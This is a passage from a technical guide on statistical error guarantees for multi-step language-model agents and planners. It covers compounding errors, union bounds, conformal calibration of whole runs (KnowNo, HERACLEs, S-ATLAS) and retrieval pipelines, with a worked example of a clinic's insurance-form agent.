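The failure rate can fall across the suite without falling within any task. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within every task, because different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Opus 4.5's official ratio is 0.09, so all three patterns are possible for it.

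Repeated runs give more information about whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours without a failure. The curve showing how often two runs both succeed should then match the single-run curve at double the task length. If the rate rises within tasks, the curves should match at less than double the length. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, Zhao estimates that they match at about 1.35 times the length, and the 95% intervals for all five leading models in that dataset lie below 2. This suggests that failure rates rise within tasks, contrary to Ord's later view.

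The result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, including that runs are independent once the task is fixed and that a short task behaves like the opening part of a longer one. When Zhao used only the tasks in the enlarged suite that humans had been timed completing, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2. Zhao also points out that difficulty may grow faster than human time, in which case the rate need not rise within a task. METR's data do not yet show whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

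Even a perfect exponential curve would not prove that independent steps cause the failures. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same exponential form to mathematical programming problems, but notes that many depend on one correct insight instead of a long chain of steps.

METR also measures tasks in human minutes, which cannot be converted directly into a number of agent steps. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than humans and may write a whole program at once where a person would build it up gradually. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, so the clinic cannot assume that a software horizon applies to filling in insurance forms.

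Suppose the clinic nevertheless knew that its agent fails on half of all twenty-step requests, and that every step has the same error rate. If errors were independent, the step error rate would be 3.4%. It would be 2.5% if no run had more than one error, and 50% if every failed run had an error at all twenty steps. If failure means a wrong final form and the agent can repair its mistakes, the step error rate could be higher still. To find it, the clinic has to label individual steps within complete runs.

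## Why a valid step guarantee can fail inside a running agent

A gate's error bound holds for inputs that resemble its calibration cases. In a running agent, the input to step 12 depends on steps 1 to 11, so it may not resemble those cases. An earlier mistake may have put the agent in a situation that no calibration case covers. Earlier gates may also have held back some kinds of requests, which changes the mix that reaches step 12.

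### How one mistake leads to others

The standard analysis of how earlier mistakes affect later steps comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that such a program influences its own future inputs. One of their test problems was a racing game. A program that copies a driver who never leaves the track gets no examples of how to return to it, so its error rate on the driver's recordings is a poor guide to what it will do once it leaves the track.

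They showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the run's length. Papers usually write this result as T²ε, where ε is the error rate per step on the expert's inputs. The formulas here use α instead, because ε already stands for the end-to-end target.

Suppose an agent errs with probability α at each step until its first error, and then gets every later step wrong. The first error falls on step t with probability α(1 − α)^(t−1), and the run then has T − t + 1 wrong steps. Summing over t, the expected number of wrong steps per run is

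Σ α(1 − α)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≤ α(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = αT(T + 1)/2

which is at most T²α. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the same derivation. It also proves that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert while it learns.

For twenty steps at 0.25% each, the sum comes to 0.52 wrong steps per run, or 517 per 1,000 requests. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, there would be 50 per 1,000. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which mistakes build up like this. The formula for that problem gives 0.51 wrong steps per run for the same values.

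### The first wrong step

The 517 wrong steps fall in about 49 of the 1,000 runs, with ten or eleven in each. The clinic counts a run as failed if it contains any wrong steps, so its failure rate is 4.9%, still within the target.

This holds more generally, because every failed run has a first wrong step. Until that step, every output that the system acted on was right, so the input is the same as in a run done correctly from the start. Let F_t be the event that the first wrong step is step t. Let C_t be the event that the gate at step t would accept a wrong output if all earlier steps had been done correctly. F_t can happen only if C_t does, so

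P(run fails) = P(F_1) + … + P(F_T) ≤ P(C_1) + … + P(C_T) ≤ α_1 + … + α_T

To calibrate for C_t, the clinic's staff can take past requests, supply the correct output at every step before t, and record the scores at step t. The levels then add up to an error bound for the whole run, even if every gate is useless after a mistake.

The earlier form of the union bound used E_t, the event that the live system acts on a wrong output at step t. Calibration on correct paths does not bound P(E_t). In the example, the agent is wrong at step 20 in 4.9% of runs, although that gate's level is 0.25%, and the twenty live error rates add up to 52%. A clinic that monitored single steps in live runs might conclude that its certificate had failed, even though the share of failed runs was still within the limit.

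Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a formal version of the argument. They consider the probability that agent and expert disagree at least once in a run. It is the same whether the agent carries out the run and the expert only states what they would have done, or the other way round. They also show that

extra cost of the agent ≤ R × P(at least one disagreement)

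where R is the largest total cost that a run can have. If each wrong step costs 1, then R is T. The probability of a disagreement is at most Tα, so the bound is T²α. If a failed run costs 1 in total, R is 1 and the bound is Tα. The two results therefore agree, and differ only in what they count.

Quadratic growth is also less common in practice than the worst case suggests. When Foster and colleagues trained programs to copy experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall in reward did not grow with the length of the run. They had scaled the reward so that longer runs could not earn more. Their theory assumes that the learning program can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives a different condition under which a program that lacks this ability can also avoid quadratic growth.

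### What the argument needs

The run stays on the correct path only if the people who help the agent are right. If the agent asks two questions per request and staff get 1% of the answers wrong, those errors can add up to 2 percentage points to the failure rate, a large part of the clinic's 5%. Their answers should also resemble those in the calibration runs. If staff wrote detailed notes during calibration but the live agent writes terse ones, the inputs to later steps will differ from those in calibration even if every step is right.

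The calibration runs must also follow correct paths. Ren and colleagues build their multi-step calibration data so that each context results from correct earlier actions.

A task can have several correct paths, however, and the agent may favor different ones than the staff do. Suppose the insurer's policy and the patient's file can correctly be opened in either order. The staff open the policy first in 95% of calibration runs, and the agent does so in 70% of live runs. If a later gate lets through a wrong output in 0.2% of requests when the policy is opened first and in 1% when the file is, its error rate is 0.24% in calibration and 0.44% in live use. The gate exceeds its 0.25% level even though nobody made an earlier mistake.

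The clinic can avoid this by letting the agent carry out the calibration runs and correcting only its wrong outputs, so that the runs follow the agent's own choices among the correct options. The labels must also accept every correct option. If each of twenty steps had two equally good options and the labels accepted only one recorded path, a perfect agent that chose at random would match that path about once in a million runs.

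The bound counts a run as a failure even if the agent later corrects its mistake, so it may greatly overstate the chance of a wrong final form. It also doesn't measure how much damage the agent does after a mistake, which matters if deleting a record is far worse than submitting a wrong form.

Ross and colleagues show that when errors can be repaired, the agent's extra cost is at most uTα, where u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. If opening the wrong file never wastes more than three steps, the clinic can expect at most 3 × 20 × 0.25% = 0.15 wasted steps per run. This bound holds only if α is the error rate on the inputs that the agent itself produces, including those that follow a mistake. Calibration on correct paths alone does not provide that rate.

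One way to get the right inputs is what Ross and colleagues call forward training. It trains the first step, runs it to produce inputs for the second, trains the second on those, and so on. The clinic could calibrate its gates in the same order, so that the calibration cases for each gate come from the system that precedes it in use. The per-step bounds would then apply to live inputs, and the ordinary union bound would hold. But twenty gates would need twenty successive rounds of labelling, and any change to gate 3 would mean recalibrating gates 4 to 20. Ross and colleagues consider forward training impractical for long runs.

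### What earlier gates let through

If the agent gives up on a request when a gate abstains, later steps get only the requests that passed.

Suppose the agent summarises the patient's file and then compares the summary with the insurer's criteria. Short files are easy to summarise but often lack details that the criteria require. The gate on summaries accepts those of 90% of the short files and 10% of the long ones. A person permanently takes over the remaining requests. For simplicity, the agent acts on every comparison it makes.

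| | Requests | Wrong comparisons if all requests got through | Requests that pass the summary gate | Wrong comparisons among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short files | 200 | 40 | 180 | 36 |
| Long files | 800 | 10 | 80 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 260 | 37 (14.2%) |

The comparison step errs on 5% of all requests but on 14.2% of those that reach it. The summary gate works as intended and lets through the files that are easy to summarise, but the comparison step happens to do badly on those files.

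The joint error does not rise, because holding back requests can only remove errors. It is 37 out of 1,000, or 3.7%, so a union bound that allowed 5% for this step still holds. But the clinic would get the wrong joint error if it multiplied an error rate for all requests by the share of requests that get through. With 5% from its calibration data and 26% from its logs, it would report 1.3%, about a third of the true figure. In the formula a_t × r_t, the selective risk r_t must be measured on requests that passed the earlier gates.

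*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the basic remedy, which is to compute the threshold only from calibration cases that pass the same selection as new requests. A new request that passes is then exchangeable with them. In the example, the clinic would run all 1,000 labelled cases through the summary gate and calibrate the comparison gate on the 260 that remain, so it could not use about three quarters of its labels for the comparison gate.

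This is simple if the summary gate is already fixed. But if the clinic uses the same cases to set both thresholds, the selection depends on the calibration data, and filtering alone may not be enough. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) covers selection thresholds that depend on the calibration set, and *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) covers selection by a preliminary prediction set, which is how a conformal gate selects cases. The clinic can also avoid the problem by using separate cases for each gate.

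Some agents repeat a step until the gate accepts the result, which can raise the joint error. Suppose each attempt is a fresh draw from the model, and the gate accepts a wrong output on at most 0.25% of attempts. With up to five attempts per request, the joint error of the step can reach 1.25%. The clinic should calibrate the whole loop as one step, or divide the level by the maximum number of attempts.

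### Correcting for a shift that the agent causes

The clinic can weight its calibration cases instead of discarding some of them. Short files make up 20% of its calibration data but 69% of the inputs to the comparison step, so each short file gets a weight of 69/20, or about 3.5. Each long file gets 31/80, or about 0.38. The weighted error rate is 14.2%, the same as in the table. Weighted conformal prediction applies the same weighting to the scores that set the threshold. It assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, which means that short files that pass the gate are no harder to compare than other short files.

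The correction is harder when an agent uses its earlier results to choose its next inputs, because the new mix of inputs then depends on those results. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) solved this for a single round, in which a model learns from measured molecules and proposes new ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the solution to many rounds.

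Their method pools the calibration cases and the new case, ignores their order, and computes the probability that each case came last. These probabilities are the weights. If the order carries no information, all n + 1 weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, computing them requires adding up the probabilities of all possible orders. The method requires the relation between inputs and right answers to stay fixed, so this relation cancels out and the weights depend only on the probabilities with which the agent chose its inputs.

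In principle this works for any joint distribution that has a density, but the exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. With 400 calibration cases and twenty rounds, it takes on the order of 10^52 evaluations. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the most recent rounds, and with three rounds the calculation takes about 74 million evaluations.

In simulated protein design, where a model repeatedly picked the next protein to measure, ordinary conformal prediction and the single-round correction both fell below their target coverage, while the new method stayed at or above it for all five rounds. With a neural network as the model, the new method maintained its target coverage for ten rounds if the weights used the last three or four rounds. It also did so over 70 rounds of active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to have labelled. However, some of the intervals for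 protein design were infinitely wide. In a gate, the equivalent is a prediction set that contains every answer, so the agent would have to ask.

These agents chose inputs with known probabilities, which are harder to obtain for a language agent. The model can supply the probabilities of its own outputs, and the probabilities of responses from databases and other programs cancel out of the weights if those programs react to the same query in the same way as before. But weighting only works for inputs that could have occurred in the calibration data. If all calibration runs follow correct paths, they contain no steps after a mistake that could be weighted. The clinic then has to rely on the first-error argument or label runs that contain mistakes.

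*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far a new version of an agent can depart from an older version known to be safe. Suppose the old version reads the insurer's full document in 90% of requests and relies on a stored summary in 10%. A new version, tuned for speed, reads the full document in 20% and relies on the summary in 80%. If the error rate is 1% with the document and 10% with the summary, the old version fails on 1.9% of requests and the new one on 8.2%.

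The method caps each probability in the new version at β times its value in the old one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 1.6, the cap for the summary is 16%, while the document stays at 20%. After rescaling, the agent uses the summary in 44% of requests and fails on 5%. In practice the clinic would not know the 1% and 10% failure rates. It would estimate the overall failure rate for each β by weighting labelled runs of the old version, with an allowance that treats the next case as a failure. It would start with a small β and raise it until the estimate exceeded the target.

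Testing several versions on the same data and deploying the most ambitious one that seems safe would lead to the same bias as choosing a budget split that way. Conformal policy control avoids this by including the choice of β in the guarantee, at a small price. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a target α of at most one half, the expected loss is at most

α + (1 − α)s

where s measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. If s is 1%, a 5% target becomes a bound of 5.95%.

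The guarantee holds on average over requests and calibration sets, and it assumes that the kinds of requests stay the same. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. In active learning on three datasets, the method kept constraint violations at the 20% target, and in some cases the model predicted better than it did without the limit. In a sequence-design task, more than 80% of the proposals became infeasible without control, and targets above 60% gave the best results. None of these experiments tested the method near the levels the clinic needs.

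All these corrections assume that the world reacts to the agent in a fixed way. But doctors might learn which wording gets a request through without questions and start to write that way, which would change the relation between inputs and right answers. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) found no earlier work on risk control in such settings. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes the strength of the reaction with a number L and shows how the reaction increases the data needed. If L is 1 or more, any method that uses a finite sample must, in at least one such environment, either miss its coverage target or return every possible answer. For the clinic, returning every answer would mean sending every request to a person.

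## Calibrating whole runs of a planner that asks people for help

If the clinic calibrates twenty gates separately, each needs an error level of about 0.25%, because the union bound assumes that their errors never overlap. Whole-run calibration avoids this assumption by giving each past run a single score and setting one threshold from those scores. Ren and colleagues developed a version for robots that plan with a language model. Both the kitchen robot and the food-sorting arm used their system, KnowNo ("Know When You Don't Know").

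### Planning as multiple choice

KnowNo turns every planning step into a multiple-choice question. It gives the language model a description of the scene, the instruction and some worked examples, and the model writes four possible actions. KnowNo shuffles them with the "not listed" option and asks the model which of the five is correct. The score of an action is the probability that the model gives to its letter.

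Scoring each option's letter instead of its full sentence removes the effect of sentence length. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so a long sentence gets a low value even if it describes the right action. Ren and colleagues tried whole-sentence scores in a simulated task with vague quantities such as "a few blocks". At the same 85% target, the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time with letter scores, and the average prediction set grew from 2.2 to 4.1 options. A standard correction for length made no difference.

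### One score per run

The calibration set consists of n runs in which every earlier action was correct, with the right action labelled at each step. Let p_t be the probability that the model gives to the right action at step t. The score of the run is the lowest of these probabilities:

m = min(p_1, …, p_T)

The cutoff c is the ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋-th lowest of the n run scores. This is the usual split conformal rule with 1 − m as the nonconformity score. At each step of a new run, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least c. If exactly one action is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

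The counting argument for single cases applies to whole runs, so a new run's score falls below c with probability at most ε. The new run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The two-number guarantee also holds, where n is now the number of runs.

### Why the robot can build the set step by step

Conformal prediction with these scores yields a set of whole plans, namely all sequences of actions whose lowest probability is at least c. The robot cannot compute this set in advance, because it sees the scene at step 2 only after it has acted at step 1. Ren and colleagues prove that it does not have to. Let S_t be the set of actions with probability at least c at step t. For any plan (y_1, …, y_T),

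lowest probability in the plan ≥ c
⇔ every action in the plan has probability ≥ c
⇔ y_t is in S_t at every step t

The set of plans is therefore the product S_1 × … × S_T, which contains every plan that takes one action from each step's set. The robot can build S_t from just the current scene and the fixed cutoff. The right plan is in the product with probability at least 1 − ε, so all T sets contain the right action with at least that probability.

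In such a run, the robot either takes the right action by itself or gets it from the person it asks, so each step starts from a correct history, as in the calibration runs. A run can go wrong only if the right action is missing from some set, and the first-error argument covers whatever happens after that.

The union bound counts a run with three misses three times, whereas whole-run calibration counts it once, because the run has only one score.

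KnowNo's guarantee is about completed plans, so a run that the person halts counts as a failure toward ε. The clinic does not count halted runs as failures, so its end-to-end error can only be lower than KnowNo's failure rate.

### A three-step example

In the short version of the clinic example, the agent opens the patient's file, finds the insurer's policy and chooses the diagnosis code. Suppose the clinic has nine past runs, with these probabilities for the right action at each step.

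| Run | File | Policy | Code | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Nine runs are too few for a 5% target, so the example uses 30%. The rank is ⌊10 × 0.3⌋ = 3, so the third-lowest run score, 0.45, is the cutoff for all three steps.

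Under the union bound, each step gets a level of 10%, and its cutoff is the lowest value in its column: 0.40 for the file, 0.35 for the policy and 0.12 for the code. All three values come from run 3, which had a badly scanned file. The union bound therefore lowers the cutoff at every step to include this one bad run.

Suppose the agent handles a new request with a cutoff of 0.45. The model gives 0.93 to one file, so the agent opens it. The model gives 0.52 and 0.46 to two policies, both above the cutoff, so the agent asks a person to pick one. The model then gives 0.70 to one code and 0.22 to another, and the agent enters the first code without asking. With separate gates, the agent would have to ask again, because 0.22 is above their cutoff of 0.12.

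A drawback of a shared cutoff is that the code step, which has the lowest score in seven of the nine runs, largely determines the cutoff for the two easier steps. The clinic could rescale each step's scores before taking the minimum, as long as it chooses the scaling without looking at the calibration runs.

### When several actions are acceptable

A step can have more than one right action, as when a person asks for a soda and both a Coke and a Sprite are on the table. In such cases, Ren and colleagues pick one acceptable plan for each calibration run. They start with the most probable acceptable first action, then keep adding the most probable acceptable next action until the plan is complete. The run's score is the lowest probability of any action in that plan.

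The person who helps must follow the same rule. Suppose the clinic's agent may open either the policy or the file first, and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the policy and 0.30 to the file. Both options pass a cutoff of 0.25, so the agent asks for help. For requests like this one, calibration covered only the path that starts with the policy. If a nurse picks the file, her choice is correct, but the guarantee does not cover the path that follows. KnowNo therefore lists the options in order of probability and asks the person to choose the first acceptable one. Staff may find it odd to have to follow the model's preference between two correct answers.

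The robot needs no such rule when it acts without asking for help. If the most probable acceptable action is below the cutoff, so are all the other acceptable ones. So a set with one member contains either the action that calibration used or a wrong one.

Allowing several right answers can also reduce how often the robot asks for help. In one kitchen scenario, the robot was told to bring something to drink, and there was a bottled tea, a Red Bull and a Pepsi on the counter. KnowNo's set contained only the tea, so the robot could act without asking.

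### Sorting toy food

The multi-step experiment used a robot arm and 28 toy food items. In each trial, three items lay on a table, and the arm had to put the ones a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the others on a green one. This person preferred healthy food, but the prompt listed only five liked and five disliked items, so the model often had to guess.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 randomly generated scenarios. Labelling them took about four hours, or 36 seconds per run, compared with an hour and a half for 400 single-step cases. They then set a success target of 75% and ran 50 trials on the real arm.

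| | Correct plan | Completed task | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Simple Set adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a chosen level. This level doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, so Ren and colleagues tuned it in simulation until the plan error rate matched KnowNo's. With the level at 75%, Simple Set asked for help at 87% of steps.

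The plan success rate is very close to the target, but with 50 trials the standard error is about six percentage points, so the experiment would not have detected a true rate of 70%. The task completion rate is just under 75%, but the guarantee covers only the plan. None of the baselines used separate gates with a union bound, so the results do not show how many questions whole-run calibration saves over that approach.

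The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the planner then asks for help more often. In the single-step kitchen task, Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters. Plan success stayed at 87%, above the 85% target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

### Help requests compound too

A three-step trial needs no help only if none of its steps triggers a question. If questions at different steps are independent, the share of trials with at least one is

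1 − (1 − 0.58)³ = 1 − 0.42³ ≈ 93%

which is close to the measured 92%. The same step rate could have produced anything from 58%, with all questions in the same trials, to 100%.

Whole-run calibration keeps the failure rate at its target however long the runs are, but it doesn't limit how often the planner asks for help. If questions at different steps are independent, the planner can ask at no more than 3.4% of steps for half of all twenty-step runs to finish without help. For 90% of runs to finish without help, it can ask at no more than about 0.5% of steps.

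How much this matters depends on what helping requires of people. The average number of questions per trial is the sum of the step rates, here 3 × 0.58 = 1.74, whether or not the questions fall in the same trials. This figure is relevant to a clinic that can answer each question in a few seconds. If someone has to stay available until the run is finished, the share of runs with at least one question is more relevant.

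In the sorting experiment, the robot needed help in all but four of the 50 trials. Since the target allows 25% of runs to fail, the robot could fail in all four unaided trials without violating the guarantee.

### Splitting a mission into smaller questions

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, reduced the number of questions by giving part of the planning to conventional software. In their system, HERACLEs, the user describes sub-tasks in ordinary language and connects them with linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on order. For example, a robot might have to deliver a pen, but only after delivering an apple or a drink. A symbolic planner, a program that follows explicit rules, chooses the next sub-task, and the language model plans only the actions within it.

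The calibration follows KnowNo, using the lowest probability over the whole mission as the score. The model scores every valid action, 17 in the main experiments, instead of writing its own options. The guarantee requires KnowNo's conditions and also that the symbolic planner finds a workable order of sub-tasks whenever one exists.

Wang and colleagues tested HERACLEs on 111 simulated missions, most with four to six sub-tasks. They ran KnowNo on the same missions after translating them into plain language by hand.

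| Model | Target | Mission success, HERACLEs | Help rate, HERACLEs | Help rate, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13b | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8b | 90% | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

HERACLEs had an advantage in this comparison because someone had already written the logical structure of each mission into its input. Another test, in which the mission was to deliver four objects in any order, shows how much this structure matters. With Llama 2-13b and a 90% target, the help rate was 10% when each delivery was a separate sub-task. It rose to 35% when Wang and colleagues merged two deliveries into one sub-task, to 50% with three merged and to 85% with all four. In the last case the symbolic planner has nothing left to divide, and HERACLEs works essentially like KnowNo. The increase is steep, though these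 are averages over only ten trials.

The clinic could likewise try having ordinary software go through the insurer's criteria one at a time and ask the model a narrow question about each, instead of asking it whether a case meets the policy. This adds steps, but a step lowers a run's score only if it has the lowest probability in the run.

In HERACLEs, Llama 3-8b planned 90% of missions correctly without help, compared with 81% for Llama 2-13b, yet it asked for help about twice as often. This may be because the cutoff depends on how low the right action's probability falls in the worst runs. A model that is usually right but sometimes gives the right action almost no probability will have a low cutoff and large sets.

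The success rates are averages over 100 repetitions, each with 20 new calibration runs per mission, so they test only the average guarantee. With 20 runs and a 95% target, the cutoff is the lowest of the 20 scores, and the true failure rate exceeds 10% in about 12% of calibration sets (0.9^20).

### Teams of robots

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams of robots. In its system, S-ATLAS, the robots choose their actions in turn, each using its own language model and a record of all earlier choices. A mission with N robots and H time steps becomes one sequence of N × H decisions, and the sequence's score is the lowest probability in it.

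KnowNo could also treat a team as a single robot that performs several actions at once. But with 28 choices per robot, two robots have 784 joint actions and fifteen have about 5 × 10^21, so Wang and colleagues could run this version only for two robots. With Llama 2-7b and a 90% target, its help rate was 88%, compared with 29% for S-ATLAS. Part of the gap may be because S-ATLAS makes two decisions for every joint one. But if each robot asks independently at 29% of its decisions, about half of the joint decisions involve a question, still well below 88%.

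They also had GPT-3.5 propose four joint actions, as KnowNo does. The four included a valid action in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 48% for three robots and 20% for ten. For three robots, proposing ten actions did no better than proposing four.

On 110 simulated household missions with one to fifteen robots, S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5 succeeded in 94.6% of cases at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. It asked for help on 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. A mission with three robots and ten time steps has 30 decisions, so if questions are independent, about 74% of such missions would need a person at least once at the lower target and 92% at the higher one.

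To avoid some of these questions, S-ATLAS lets the team choose again in a different order, up to W times, before asking a person when a robot's set has several members. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps the guarantee intact because the order may also vary in the calibration runs. But the system changes the order only after an ambiguous result, and it stops as soon as every robot has a single option. Suppose missions have one step, and each of two orders, used alone, leaves out the right action in 5% of them. If the second order's misses all fall on missions where the first order gave an ambiguous set, and each miss by either order leaves a single wrong option, the team acts wrongly in 10% of missions.

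HERACLEs carries a similar risk, since it requests a different sub-task from the symbolic planner before it requests help from a person. Its measured success rates stayed above the targets, so the effect may be small in practice. The S-ATLAS success rates don't measure this effect, because Wang and colleagues set W to 0 for those tests.

### Training for smaller sets

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the language model itself to need less help. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the right action but takes no account of the cutoff. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for wrong actions that would end up in the prediction set. For each training example, the loss is

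−log p_right + w × max(0, p_rival − c), with the second term only if p_right ≥ c

Here p_rival is the highest probability among the wrong actions and w sets the weight of the penalty. If the right action has 0.60, its rival 0.38 and the cutoff is 0.30, the excess is 0.08. It vanishes once the rival drops below 0.30, which is also the point at which the robot can act alone. While the right action is still below the cutoff, only the first term applies, so the model learns to find the right action before it learns to exclude others. (The actual training uses a smooth version of the condition.)

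The cutoff changes as the model improves, so the training procedure periodically recomputes it from whole runs. After training, the user calibrates the finished model as usual, and the guarantee holds whether or not the training worked. Wang and colleagues report smaller sets and lower help rates than with ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier conformal training method.

Other recent work addresses HERACLEs' requirement that users write in a formal language. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies conformal prediction to translating ordinary instructions into temporal logic, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a selective form of conformal prediction for a similar task. A planner that relied on such a translation could fail in the translation or in the plan. By the union bound, the clinic would have to divide its 5% error allowance between them, for instance 2% for the translation and 3% for the plan.

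### Longer runs

Each additional step is another chance for the right action to get a low probability, so longer runs have lower scores. How fast the cutoff falls as runs get longer depends on whether the low probabilities occur in the same runs. Suppose that at each step, the right action gets a probability below x in a fraction x² of cases, so it gets less than 0.1 in 1% of cases. For a 5% target and a large calibration set, the cutoffs are as follows.

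| Steps | Union bound | Whole run, steps independent | Whole run, same probability at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

If the model gives 0.90 to one action and 0.06 to another, the agent acts alone when the cutoff is 0.22 but has to ask for help when it is 0.05. Whole-run calibration is hardly better than the union bound when steps are independent, and it helps only to the extent that difficult steps cluster in the same runs. The clinic doesn't need to know how strongly they cluster, because the run scores already reflect it.

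The length of the runs must also match the calibration data. If the clinic calibrates on twenty-step runs and the agent later takes forty steps, the failure rate would rise from 5% to about 9.8%, assuming errors are independent and equally likely at each step. HERACLEs and S-ATLAS treat length as part of the randomly drawn mission, so runs can differ in length as long as the mix of lengths stays the same.

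Even then, the guarantee is an average over short and long runs. Suppose half of the clinic's requests take eight steps and half take twenty, with the same independent error rate at every step. If the overall failure rate is 5%, about 2.9% of short runs and 7.1% of long runs fail. If the share of long runs grows to 90%, the overall rate rises to about 6.7%.

### Errors that the score does not include

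KnowNo's guarantee requires that the robot execute its actions reliably and that the text given to the model describe the scene correctly. In the kitchen trials, the robot executed about 86% of its actions successfully, which explains why some correct plans did not lead to completed tasks.

Ren and colleagues avoided most such errors in the sorting experiment by preparing the scenes and objects. The object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they did not put these items in the same scene. They also stuck clear tape on some toys so that the suction gripper could hold them. Without such preparation, the small gap between correct plans and completed tasks would probably be larger.

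For the clinic's agent, a misread scan would be a perception error, and a program that writes the right code into the wrong field would be an execution error. If the clinic can bound the rate of such errors separately, it can add that bound to the planning error. In the HERACLEs paper, Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, multiplying the model's probability by an estimate of the chance that the robot can carry out the action, and calibrating on the product.

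A set with one member also does not mean the instruction was clear. In one kitchen scenario, a person asked the robot to put "the soda" in "the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's set contained only one action, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers. In their data, the two drawers were equally likely to be right, so a robot that always chose the top one without asking would be wrong on at least half of such requests. The guarantee allows this if the robot does well enough on other requests.

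## Calibrating pipelines and tool-using agents as a whole

KnowNo and its successors calibrate planners that choose one action after another. Many other systems follow a fixed sequence of stages, such as searching for documents and then answering from them. If the stages are known in advance, the designer can give each one its own threshold or use a single score for the whole run.

### Dividing the error between search and answer

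In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up passages and a language model answers from them. *TRAQ* (2023) builds one prediction set for the passages and another for the answers, then combines them. The combined set has a chosen probability of containing an answer with the right content, in any wording.

The union bound applies here because the combined set lacks a right answer only if the search misses the relevant passage or the model, given that passage, leaves out every right answer. The clinic could split its 5% error allowance between these two failures.

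The split affects how many answers remain. Suppose a 1% level for the search keeps twelve passages, and a 4% level for the answers yields two from each. The combined set then has up to 24 answers. With the levels reversed, there might be four passages with three answers each, so at most twelve. *TRAQ* looks for settings that keep the combined set small using Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on earlier results. A small set matters for a gate that acts only when one answer is left, because every extra passage can add a second answer, which leads to a question instead of an action.

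Search engines often use a fast program to retrieve candidate documents and a slower one to rank them. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, set a separate limit for each stage. The first, α₁, caps the average share of relevant documents that retrieval misses. The second, α₂, caps a loss that is computed on the final list and gives more weight to the most relevant documents. The final list can contain only documents that retrieval found, so its loss already includes retrieval's misses, and adding α₁ to α₂ would count them twice.

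Their procedure looks for pairs of thresholds that satisfy both limits and picks the pair that gives the shortest final list on the calibration data. In a test on web-search data with both limits at 10%, the chosen pair missed only 0.7% of relevant documents in retrieval and had a final loss of 9.8%, and its final lists averaged 68 documents. A variant that missed 9.9% in retrieval needed 77 documents for nearly the same final loss, probably because the second stage cannot recover documents missed in the first and so has to keep more of the rest.

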